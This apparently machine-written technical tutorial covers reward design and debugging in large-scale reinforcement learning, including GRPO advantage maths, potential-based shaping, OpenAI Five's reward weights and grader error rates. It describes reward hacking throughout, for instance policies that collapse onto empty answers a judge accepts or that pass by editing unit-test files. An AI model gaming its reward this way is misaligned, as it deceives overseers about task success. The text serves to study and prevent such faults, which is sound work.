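# Curriculum Design and Reward Debugging in Large-Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning

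## Rewards, task distributions and what a training run learns from them

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the outcome and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, the system is a neural network. Engineers have trained game-playing programs and robot controllers this way for years, and since 2022 they have applied it to large language models at scale. They choose which tasks the network practises and how to score its attempts, and an optimisation algorithm uses the scores to adjust the network's behaviour. Curriculum design means choosing those tasks and how they change during training. Reward debugging means finding and fixing places where the scoring departs from what the designers intended.

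### Policy, return and advantage

The *policy* is the network being trained, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes its parameters. At each step $t$, it receives a state $s_t$, such as a camera image or a board position, and assigns a probability to every available action. The system draws an action $a_t$ from those probabilities, the environment moves to a new state, and a *grader* gives a reward, a single number that is very often zero. The grader may be game code, a unit test, an answer checker, a learned reward model or another language model acting as judge. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, recorded for training.

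A language model fits the same scheme. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token (a word or fragment of a word). Appending the token produces the next state, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The reward usually arrives once, at the end.

Training aims to raise the expected *discounted return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

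$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps later counts for about 0.37. Nearly all language-model training uses $\gamma = 1$. Yang and colleagues point out that a lower value would make a correct answer worth less the longer it ran. Training would then favour short answers even though the grader has no rule about length.

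A return means little without something to compare it with. A score of 0.8 is good where the policy usually gets 0.2 and poor where it usually gets 0.95. The *advantage* $A_t$ is the difference between the return that follows an action and the return the policy would have expected from that state anyway. The policy-gradient update uses it as a weight:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

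Here $J(\theta)$ is the expected return, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to shift the parameters to make action $a_t$ more probable in state $s_t$. The update moves the parameters in this direction if the advantage $A_t$ is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, with a larger step when $A_t$ is larger in magnitude. The designers' intentions affect the update only through $A_t$.

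### Group-relative policy optimisation

Someone has to supply the "expected anyway" part. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second network to predict it, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which many language-model runs now use. The policy answers the same prompt $G$ times, the grader scores each answer, and the group serves as its own yardstick:

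$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If a grader accepts only the first of four answers to a problem, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a population standard deviation of 0.433. The accepted answer gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73$, and each of the others gets $(0 - 0.25) / 0.433 = -0.58$. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so if the policy made a mistake in the accepted answer and later corrected it, the tokens containing the mistake also get +1.73.

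Implementations differ in small ways that matter when reproducing a number. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation, and that a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The calculation above divided the sum of squared deviations by $G$. Dividing by $G-1$ instead gives estimates of +1.5 and −0.5 for the same four rewards.

The two operations in the formula are not equally innocent. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that subtracting the mean changes nothing but a constant that the learning rate can absorb, whereas dividing by the standard deviation changes what the run optimises. For rewards of 0 or 1 with $k$ of $G$ answers accepted, they prove that the whole update from one prompt is

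$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average directions that would make the accepted and the rejected answers more likely. The multiplier is 0.433 in the example and 0.5 when two answers of four pass; a group whose answers all score alike gives no update. Without the division the multiplier would be $\sigma^2$, or 0.1875 against 0.25. Division therefore gives relatively more weight to problems the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves, a bias that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes.

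If a grader accepts only one answer in a group of sixteen, that answer's advantage is +3.87, compared with +1 for each accepted answer in an evenly split group. If the grader accepted it by mistake, training reinforces a wrong answer with the largest advantage possible in a group of that size.

The method also uses a clipping rule, which removes the incentive to move an answer's probability beyond a set range in one update, and a penalty on *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference policy. This penalty can be weak. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model, R1-Zero, whose training used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited how far the policy moved from a recent version of itself, not from its starting point.

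### Why task faults and reward faults look alike

The formulas so far deal with one prompt. A run averages over prompts $q$ that the *sampler*, the part of the system that picks tasks, draws with probability $P(q)$. Writing $o$ for a complete answer and $r(q,o)$ for its reward, the expected update for the plain policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_q P(q) \sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\; r(q,o)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q).$$

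*DeepSeekMath* makes the same separation, splitting any such update into a data source, a reward function and an algorithm that combines them. The task distribution and the reward enter only as a product, $P(q)\,r(q,o)$, so doubling a problem's weight in the sampler has the same effect as doubling its reward. This equivalence doesn't hold in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards and so cancels any constant multiplier on them. The update still depends on which prompts the sampler draws and which answers the grader scores as good.

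A policy may make no progress in geometry because the sampler never draws geometry problems, or because it draws plenty but the answer checker cannot parse a degree sign and rejects every correct answer. In both cases, geometry contributes nothing to the update.

Partial grader faults are harder to see. Suppose the policy solves half of a set of problems and the grader wrongly rejects half of the correct solutions. The recorded pass rate, the share of attempts the grader accepts, is 25%, so the set looks difficult. A team might reasonably respond by switching to easier problems, even though the fault is in the grader. The wrong rejections also teach the policy to avoid correct solutions. If a group of four attempts contains two correct answers and the grader rejects one, the rejected answer gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as the wrong ones. A change in the task distribution can also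 look like a reward problem. Answers that grow steadily shorter suggest a reward that favours brevity, but a sampler that has drifted towards problems with short solutions would produce the same curve.

R1-Zero's performance and answer length both jumped at step 8,200 of training, when the cap on answers rose from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the jump to the new cap. The scoring rule did not change. Presumably many answers had been hitting the old limit before they reached a result the checker could accept, in which case the earlier scores understated what the policy could do. Someone looking only at the reward curve could not have distinguished the effect of the new cap from a change in the grader.

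### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

The *proxy reward* is the reward the run computes and optimises. The *true reward* is the quality the designers want, which they can usually measure only on a sample and with extra effort. For R1-Zero, the proxy gave equal weight to a correctness check on the final answer and a format check, while the designers wanted good reasoning. A *reward bug* is any difference between the proxy and true rewards that training can act on, whether it comes from the specification, the code or the grader. For example, a checker's misreading of Finnish answers becomes a reward bug only once the policy starts writing in Finnish. *Reward hacking* occurs when the policy raises its proxy reward by exploiting a reward bug while the true reward stalls or falls.

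Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy score and lower the true one, that is, if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room adds 1 to the true reward. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but lower on the true reward (1 against 2). If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because the proxy and the true reward never rank two choices of rooms in opposite orders. This proxy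 is still unsatisfactory, since a robot can get the maximum proxy reward without ever cleaning the kitchen.

Even this limited safety holds only if the robot makes all-or-nothing choices, whereas neural policies act with probabilities. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the attic-and-bedroom proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. One that never cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 60% of the time scores 0.6 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy while cutting the true reward by more than half. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, every proxy is hackable except in trivial cases, where one of the rewards is constant or the two rank all policies identically.

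Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if a bad change of policy exists, whether or not training would find it, so a hackable proxy does not mean that every run will go wrong. The definition's inventors call it conservative, and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately imperfect proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice. It starts from a base policy under which proxy and true reward are correlated, as average traffic speed and short commutes are under ordinary human driving. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict of the two definitions. It gives a team a threshold to measure against, but the threshold is low.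 A policy that improves a great deal and then loses half the gain to an exploit is still above the base policy, though the team would want to know about the loss.

### What a curriculum can change

A *curriculum* is a rule that changes, during training, what the policy meets. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL*, sort such rules by what they control, and *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) covers much of the same ground. Four things are open to change:

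- the tasks sampled, meaning which problems, levels or goals the policy practises and in what proportions;
- the starting state, for example a robot hand that begins next to the object, or a language model that begins with most of a solution already written, with the start moving further back as the policy improves;
- the environment settings, such as physical parameters, the strength of opponents or the number of tokens allowed;
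- the reward terms, for example partial credit for each unit test passed, which later gives way to credit only for passing them all.

Curriculum learning predates deep learning. Portelas and colleagues trace it to a 1985 system that learned to balance a pole on a cart, first with long, light poles and then with shorter, heavier ones. They consider a curriculum successful if the policy does well on the target tasks after a given amount of training, regardless of how it does on the practice tasks.

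Any of these changes can move the average reward without a change in skill. If the sampler switches from problems with an 80% pass rate to problems with a 40% pass rate, the average halves even though the policy is as good as before. Changing a reward term also changes the proxy itself, so scores from before and after the change aren't directly comparable.

### What scale changes

On a small problem, an engineer who suspects the reward is faulty can change it, rerun the training and compare the results. This is mostly impractical for large runs. OpenAI Five trained in a single run of ten months, during which its code and environment changed about every two weeks. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) judged retraining after each change prohibitive. Smaller trial runs help, but they can't show faults that appear only later in training.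 *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared design choices at 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour), partly because some choices became unstable beyond that point. The final comparisons, each with one component of the recipe changed, took 16,000 GPU-hours.

The training infrastructure can also disrupt a run. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that hardware faults forced full restarts of the job while NVIDIA was training the model. Large systems also generate rollouts and update the policy at the same time on separate machines, so some rollouts come from a slightly outdated copy of the policy. A kink in the reward curve may come from hardware, code changes, the sampler or the grader, as well as from something the policy has learned.

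People also can't read everything the policy writes. R1-Zero's training scored 512 answers at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. Reading them would take one person about 44 working years at one minute per answer, a low estimate for texts that could run to tens of thousands of tokens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports more than 80 million rollout executions across twelve production jobs, with capacity reaching 8,576 GPUs for generating text and 1,920 for training. An exploit that appears in one rollout in 10,000 would occur about 8,000 times in 80 million rollouts, and the grader would score it every time. Someone who read 10,000 random rollouts would have a 37% chance of never seeing it.

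## Building the reward: outcomes, shaping terms and graders

A reward designer first decides whether to reward only the final outcome or also progress towards it. An outcome reward, such as 1 for a won game and 0 for a lost one, is easy to state and close to what the designers want, but a policy that almost never succeeds learns almost nothing from it. If the policy solves a task once in a thousand attempts, only 1.6% of groups of sixteen attempts contain a success, and under GRPO the other 98.4% produce no update.

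### Outcome reward or shaped reward

In the computer game Dota 2, two teams of five "heroes" fight to destroy each other's main building. OpenAI's first Dota system played a reduced version with one hero a side. Its reward included *shaping terms*, extra rewards for intermediate progress, such as kills and "last hits" (striking the killing blow on a computer-controlled unit, which earns gold). OpenAI (2018) then tested a pure outcome reward, based only on winning or losing. Training was about ten times slower, and the learning curve, usually smooth, flattened partway. The policy reached 70 on TrueSkill, a rating computed from match results, about the level of a semi-professional player. OpenAI's best one-against-one bot, trained with the shaped reward, had reached 90.

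The win-only run used 4,500 CPU cores and 16 GPUs. OpenAI gave no comparable figure for the best bot, so part of the 20-point gap may come from a difference in the amount of training.

Berner and colleagues later ran a small-scale version of the test in the full five-a-side game. The policy rewarded only for winning reached 155 on a different TrueSkill scale, where a hand-scripted bot scores about 100, but it needed far more training than the shaped-reward baseline. It played the opening poorly but coordinated its fights well near the end of the game, when the reward was close in time.

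The two runs also used different discount factors. A 45-minute game has about 20,000 steps. The win-only run used $\gamma = 0.99996$, so at the start of the game, a win at the end counted for about 0.45 of its full value. The baseline had a horizon of about 180 seconds, or $\gamma \approx 0.9993$, which would have reduced the same win to less than a millionth of its value. Shaping terms let a team train with a short horizon because they provide a useful learning signal every few seconds.

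Some shaping terms are unnecessary. The one-against-one bot learned "creep blocking", standing in front of its own side's units to slow their advance, from a reward designed to teach it. A two-against-two policy, left training while a colleague was on holiday, later learned the same trick without such a reward.

Yang and colleagues argue that an outcome reward lets the policy find strategies nobody thought to reward, and that every added shaping term gives it something more to exploit. But a policy can also earn an outcome reward by reaching the right result for the wrong reasons. A sensible default is to start with the outcome reward and add shaping terms only if the policy succeeds too rarely to learn.

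### Potential-based shaping

A careless shaping term can lead an agent to pursue the shaping reward instead of the goal. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle rider and rewarded it for driving towards a target, with no penalty for driving away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the rider went in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point and was rewarded for doing so.

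The fault is easy to reproduce with two states, A and B, and a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose the designers pay +1 for each step from A to B, because B is nearer the goal, and nothing for the step back. A policy that shuttles between the two for ever earns

$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 50.$$

If reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, the best policy under this reward function never reaches it. Subtracting 1 on the return step nearly fixes the problem, but discounting makes that later penalty slightly smaller than the earlier bonus. Each loop still yields a net reward of 0.01, and looping forever yields a discounted total of about 0.5.

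Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found the form of shaping term that closes the gap completely. The designers choose a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that expresses how promising it is. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, the shaping term is

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

By the theorem, adding $F$ to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any potential $\Phi$. In the example, let $\Phi(A) = 0$ and $\Phi(B) = 1$. The step to B adds $0.99 \times 1 - 0 = 0.99$ to the reward, and the step back adds $0.99 \times 0 - 1 = -1$. The second step is discounted by 0.99, so the loop adds $0.99 - 0.99 = 0$ in total.

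The reason is a cancellation. Over a rollout of $T$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. In an endless rollout with bounded potentials and $\gamma < 1$, the term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ goes to zero. In a finite rollout, designers remove it by setting the potential of every final state to zero. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount and cannot change their ranking. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formal proof, in which shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the best achievable return of every action in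 state $s$, so the best action stays the same.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that any other form of added reward can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment, unless the designers know more about their environment.

The theorem concerns which policy is best, but a run may still take a long time to find it. A useful potential approximates the return still available from each state. Klassen describes a grid world in which each step carries a penalty of 1 and a move goes in the intended direction about 80% of the time. The potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, which is roughly the return from the remaining steps. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several learning algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as starting the learner with the potential as its initial estimate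 of returns, so a poor potential gives the learner a poor starting estimate.

When a language model is trained with GRPO, all the answers in a group start from the same prompt. With $\gamma = 1$ and a final potential of zero, a potential-based term summed over an answer therefore adds the same $-\Phi(s_0)$ to every score, and subtracting the group mean removes it. Such a term can have an effect only if training credits individual steps or tokens. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a token-level version that uses a model of answer length as the potential. This spreads information about length over the whole answer without adding a final reward for brevity.

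For finite episodes, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) requires only that the shaping potential be zero in final states, a condition that is easy to break in code. Suppose a robot's potential is its closeness to a target, and an episode also ends if the robot falls. If a fall near the target keeps its potential of 0.9, the policy gets more reward by falling there than by standing safely farther away.

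The second condition concerns potentials that change during training. The vision-language paper relies on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee still holds under such changes, while *Length Value Model* recommends a fixed potential because the standard guarantee doesn't cover one learned alongside the policy. For the terms to cancel in practice, the number subtracted when the policy leaves a state must equal the number added when it arrived, and recomputing the potential between those two moments breaks that equality.

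Many shaping terms in use are not potential-based. Text2Reward and Eureka, two systems in which a language model writes the reward code, produce general rewards that the policy-invariance theorem does not cover. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad output can change the optimal policy, and recommends that teams use a potential or justify doing without one. A one-time milestone bonus is a common compromise. The policy can't collect it repeatedly, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that it can still change which route the policy prefers. Suppose a goal worth 10 is ten steps away by the direct route and twenty by a detour that passes a milestone worth 2 at step ten. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the direct route is worth 9.0 and the detour 10.0. Bonuses given at every step are riskier, because they can reward the policy for delaying the end of the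 task.

Language model researchers often use "shaping" more loosely. Yang and colleagues list terms for answer length, format, style and grammar, including a penalty that grows as an answer runs past a set length. These terms reward or penalize properties of the finished answer, so they change which answer is best, usually on purpose. They are part of the task specification and need the same scrutiny as the outcome reward.

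### Scale and balance between terms

Once a reward has several terms, their relative sizes decide what the policy learns first and what it will give up. OpenAI Five, the five-a-side Dota system, had a long list of them. Berner and colleagues published the weights:

| Event | Weight | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Change in the main building's health, as a fraction of full health | 5 | every hero on the team |
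| Destroying a barracks | 6 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower, from the outermost tier to the innermost | 2.25, 3, 4.5, 2.25 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 | every hero on the team |
| Unlocking "megas", a stronger type of unit | 4 | every hero on the team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a hero | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Death of the team's courier | −2 | every hero on the team |
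| Death of the hero | −1 | that hero |
| Gold gained, per unit | 0.006 | that hero |
| Gold spent without using the courier, per unit | 0.0006 | that hero |
| Experience gained, per point | 0.002 | that hero |
| Change in health, as a fraction of the maximum | 2 | that hero |
| Change in mana (energy for spells), as a fraction of the maximum | 0.75 | that hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | that hero |
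| Last hit | −0.16 | that hero |
| Deny (killing a friendly unit before the enemy can) | 0.15 | that hero |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | that hero |

The negative weights for kills and last hits correct for double counting. A last hit already brings gold and experience, which have their own weights, and the −0.16 reduces the total to about 0.4. One event in the game can trigger several lines of the table, so anyone who reads each line separately will misjudge what the policy earns for an action.

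The agent receives two-thirds of a building's reward as the building loses health and the last third when it falls, so the agent still gets some reward for an attack that the enemy drives off. The health term gives more weight to changes in a hero's health when the hero has little left. Health at a fraction $x$ of the maximum is worth $(x + 1 - (1-x)^4)/2$, which is 0.72 at half health. With the weight of 2, falling from full health to half lowers the reward by 0.56, and losing the remaining half lowers it by 1.44.

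Berner and colleagues then subtracted the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. The system trained by playing against itself, and OpenAI says the subtraction stops the policies from finding situations in which both sides gain. Without it, a policy playing both sides could have raised its reward by prolonging the game so that every hero collected more gold. If every hero on both sides collects 600 gold, each earns 3.6 before the subtraction and 0 after it. If each hero on one side collects 1,000 gold and each hero on the other collects 600, the rewards after subtraction are +2.4 per hero on the first side and −2.4 per hero on the second.

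The next adjustment corrects for heroes growing stronger during a game. A hero that struggles to kill one weak unit early on can later kill many with a single stroke. Without a correction, rewards would be much larger late in the game, and training would concentrate there. Berner and colleagues therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by $0.6^{T/10}$, where $T$ is the game time in minutes. After 40 minutes the factor is 0.13, which reduces the reward for destroying a barracks from 6 to 0.78, while the reward for winning stays at 5. Another parameter, team spirit, controlled how much the five heroes shared their rewards.

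Berner and colleagues write that they modelled this reward loosely on potential-based shaping and that the theorem's guarantees "do not apply here". One reason, visible in the table, is that a hero keeps the reward for gold after spending or losing it, whereas a potential based on gold in hand would take the reward back. The team set the weights at the start of the project, using its members' knowledge of the game, and changed them only slightly when new versions of the game appeared.

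The resulting system beat the world champions in April 2019, so a reward without guarantees can work. Unlike many teams, this one could measure the true reward, winning, at any time by playing matches. The win-only experiment removed all the partial rewards at once, so it cannot show which weights mattered. Mistakes are also hard to notice in long reward functions. OpenAI found a bug that gave a large negative reward for reaching level 25, in code that had already trained agents to beat amateur teams.

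Many language-model rewards score an answer against a *rubric*, a checklist of weighted criteria, by adding up the weights of the criteria the answer meets. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one. For example, a medical rubric might give 5 points for telling the patient to seek emergency care and 2 points for each of five minor items, for a total of 15. An answer that covers every minor item but omits the warning scores 10/15, or 0.67. An answer with the warning and two minor items scores lower, at 9/15, or 0.60. Grouping the essential criteria, so that an answer gets credit for them only if it meets them all, limits this problem.

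Penalties need a decision too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes the standard formula, which subtracts points for bad behaviour and cuts the total off at zero. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a version that gives points for avoiding bad behaviour. Under this second formula, an empty answer to a rubric with weights of 6, 2 and −2 scores 2/10, because it has avoided the one listed fault. Under the first it scores 0, but so does every answer whose penalties outweigh its merits, and the policy gets no signal for making such an answer less bad. (The rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' own experiments had no negative weights.)

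Under GRPO, giving a reward term a small weight may not keep its influence small. Suppose the reward is 1 for correctness and 0.05 for good formatting, and the policy gives four wrong answers, one of them well formatted. The rewards are 0.05, 0, 0 and 0. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the well-formatted answer has an advantage of +1.73, the same as a single correct answer would have had. On problems the policy can't yet solve, the formatting reward therefore determines the entire update. One remedy is to give the formatting reward only when the answer is correct.

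### Graders for language models

Game code reads kills and gold directly from the game state, but a language model's output is text, and each kind of grader examines only part of what makes that text good.

| Grader | What it examines | What it misses | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-answer checker | the final answer, against a reference | the reasoning; valid answers in unexpected forms | a reference answer for every problem | rejects correct answers |
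| Unit tests | what a program does on chosen inputs | all other inputs | writing the tests; running code in isolation | accept wrong programs |
| Learned reward model | the whole answer, scored from past preferences | facts the text does not reveal | preference labels; one model run per answer | overrates length, tone and formatting |
| Language-model judge with a rubric | each written criterion | qualities the rubric omits | a verdict on every criterion | credits criteria the answer only partly meets |

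*Exact-answer checkers* extract the final answer, put it into a standard form and compare it with a reference. They take almost no compute to run. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such automatic rewards and found that exact-answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, for instance "0.5" where the reference is "1/2". Two configurations of the same software library can disagree about many answers. Checkers also sometimes accept wrong answers. One accepted any answer within 1 of the reference whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, presumably because of a tolerance meant for rounding.

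A checker of this kind gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that rewarding only the answer encourages a policy to guess and then write reasoning to match. Whether rewarding a lucky guess is an error depends on the true reward. If the designers want only correct answers, the guess should earn full reward.

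*Unit tests* run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They tend to accept wrong programs, because a wrong program passes if none of the tests reaches its fault. But Gupta and Joshi found that tests a language model had written to repair weak test suites were often defective and rejected the reference solution. They conclude that the direction of a grader's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on the family it belongs to, so the last column of the table is only a first guess. Formal proof checkers come closest to certainty, but they certify only that a proof establishes the formal statement. If someone has translated the problem into the wrong statement, a valid proof earns full reward for solving a different problem. Unit tests also need to be isolated from the policy, since a policy that can edit the test files can make any program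 pass.

*Learned reward models* cover qualities that no rule can check, such as clarity or tact. Engineers collect pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one, and train a network to give it the higher score. The usual training formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ to

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}},$$

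where $r$ is the network's score. Only differences enter the formula, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. Wang and colleagues explain the typical error by what the labels contain. Confident tone, tidy formatting and length often accompany answers that people prefer, and they are easier to learn than accuracy. Optimisation then drives the policy towards texts unlike any in the labelled pairs, where those surface features dominate the score.

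A variant, the process reward model, scores each step of a solution. It gives dense feedback, as a shaping term does, but needs a label for every step. Teams can generate these labels automatically by checking how often a partial solution leads to a correct answer, though Yang and colleagues cite work in which human labels were better. Process scores are also sensitive to style. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a process reward model that lost 43% of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its answers.

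*Language-model judges* can apply a rubric to open-ended answers without a reference solution, and people can read the criteria to see what earns reward. The cost grows with the number of criteria. With ten criteria per answer, a run the size of R1-Zero's, which had 5.3 million answers, would need 53 million verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues note that a strong judge is much more expensive than a weak one, which is partly why teams keep using weak ones.

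One study compared a weak and a strong training judge with a panel of three frontier models on medical and scientific questions. It sorted 53,447 verdicts in which the training judge gave credit that the whole panel refused. In 36%, the judge had accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion, such as giving a drug's dose when the rubric asked for both the dose and the side effects. In 35%, it had credited something the answer never stated. In the remaining 29%, it had matched loosely, accepting a related idea or the right general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. A criterion that makes a single explicit claim leaves less room for the most common error with either judge.

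A better judge cannot make up for an incomplete rubric. Even with the strong judge, models grading by the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, while models judging overall quality without the rubric preferred the original policy's. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that criteria that reward the presence of items encourage longer answers with more claims, though their evidence is correlational.

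Teams can combine graders to offset their weaknesses. A rule-based checker is usually right when it accepts an answer, so only its rejections need rechecking. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that sends those rejections to a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The system improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points and lengthened each training step by 6%. Another hybrid improved results by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. The added model also accepts some wrong answers, and Gupta and Joshi note that the first system's false acceptance rate is unreported.

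A grader's greater accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't guarantee a better reward. One model-based verifier was far more accurate than the rule-based checker it replaced, but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that some verifiers trained to classify answers more accurately were easier for the policy to hack. During training, the policy keeps producing answers that the fixed set doesn't contain, and it repeats those the grader overrates.

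## Testing the reward before training

A few quick tests before training can catch faults that would otherwise surface only after weeks of computing, though no test can cover everything a policy will later produce. The quickest test needs no machine learning.

### Scripted policies

Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified if it doesn't rank outcomes in the same order as the true reward. A team can check part of that order using behaviours whose true ranking it already knows. Four are easy to script for almost any task: doing nothing, acting at random, doing the task well and attempting an obvious cheat. The team runs each script through the reward code that training will use, records every term separately, and checks that the script that does the task well scores highest.

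Suppose a robot arm has to put a block on a shelf. An episode ends when the arm succeeds or after 200 steps. The reward is 10 for success, −0.02 for each step in which the arm moves, and a shaping term of 0.05 for each step in which the gripper touches the block.

| Script | Success | Movement | Touching | Total, 200-step limit | Total, 400-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
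| Act at random, touching the block on 1 step in 40 | 0 | −4 | +0.25 | −3.75 | −7.5 |
| Shelve the block in 100 steps, touching it for 60 | +10 | −2 | +3 | 11 | 11 |
| Reach the block in 10 steps, then hold it still | 0 | −0.2 | +9.5 | 9.3 | 19.3 |

Shelving the block scores highest with a limit of 200 steps, but holding it scores highest with 400. A team that plans to lengthen episodes during training therefore needs to run the scripts at every planned length, using the training run's discount factor. Even with the 200-step limit, shelving's lead over holding shrinks from 1.7 to 0.3 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

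The policy will probably learn to stop moving first, because a new policy acts more or less at random, which earns −3.75 in the table, and stopping is the easiest improvement. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL*, a checklist for engineers, warns that a policy may settle on whichever term is easiest to optimise. It suggests tracking each term, adjusting the weights, or multiplying terms instead of adding them, so that a high score on one cannot make up for failure on another. It also advises keeping rewards between −1 and 1, because terms on a much larger scale outweigh the rest.

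The team can check the sign and size of a term by writing two scripts that differ only in the behaviour the term concerns, then comparing the difference in their rewards with one worked out by hand. If the arm makes ten extra movements, the total should fall by 0.2. A rise of 0.2 means the sign is flipped, which caused an OpenAI failure described later. A fall of 20 suggests a mistake in the units. Some scripts should start in rare states. Placing a Dota hero just below level 25 and letting it advance would have exposed the large negative reward that OpenAI found only after training.

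For a language model, the scripts are fixed answers: an empty one, one copied from a different problem, the reference solution, and one that only looks like an answer. Even crude answers can fool a modern judge. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which a Llama-3-70B judge accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases 80.6% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 accepted them 6.0% of the time. In another experiment, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly onto empty answers that the judge accepted. Grading an empty answer to every problem before training would have tested for this with very little compute.

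### Measuring the grader's errors

Scripts cover only a few extreme behaviours, but a grader also makes mistakes on ordinary answers. To measure how often, the team samples answers from the policy it is about to train and has people label them without seeing the grader's output. Comparing the human labels with the grader's output gives the false positive rate $f$, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and the false negative rate $n$, the share of correct answers that it rejects.

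Let $s$ be the true solve rate, the share of the policy's answers that are correct. The grader accepts a fraction $1-n$ of the correct answers and a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones, so the observed pass rate is

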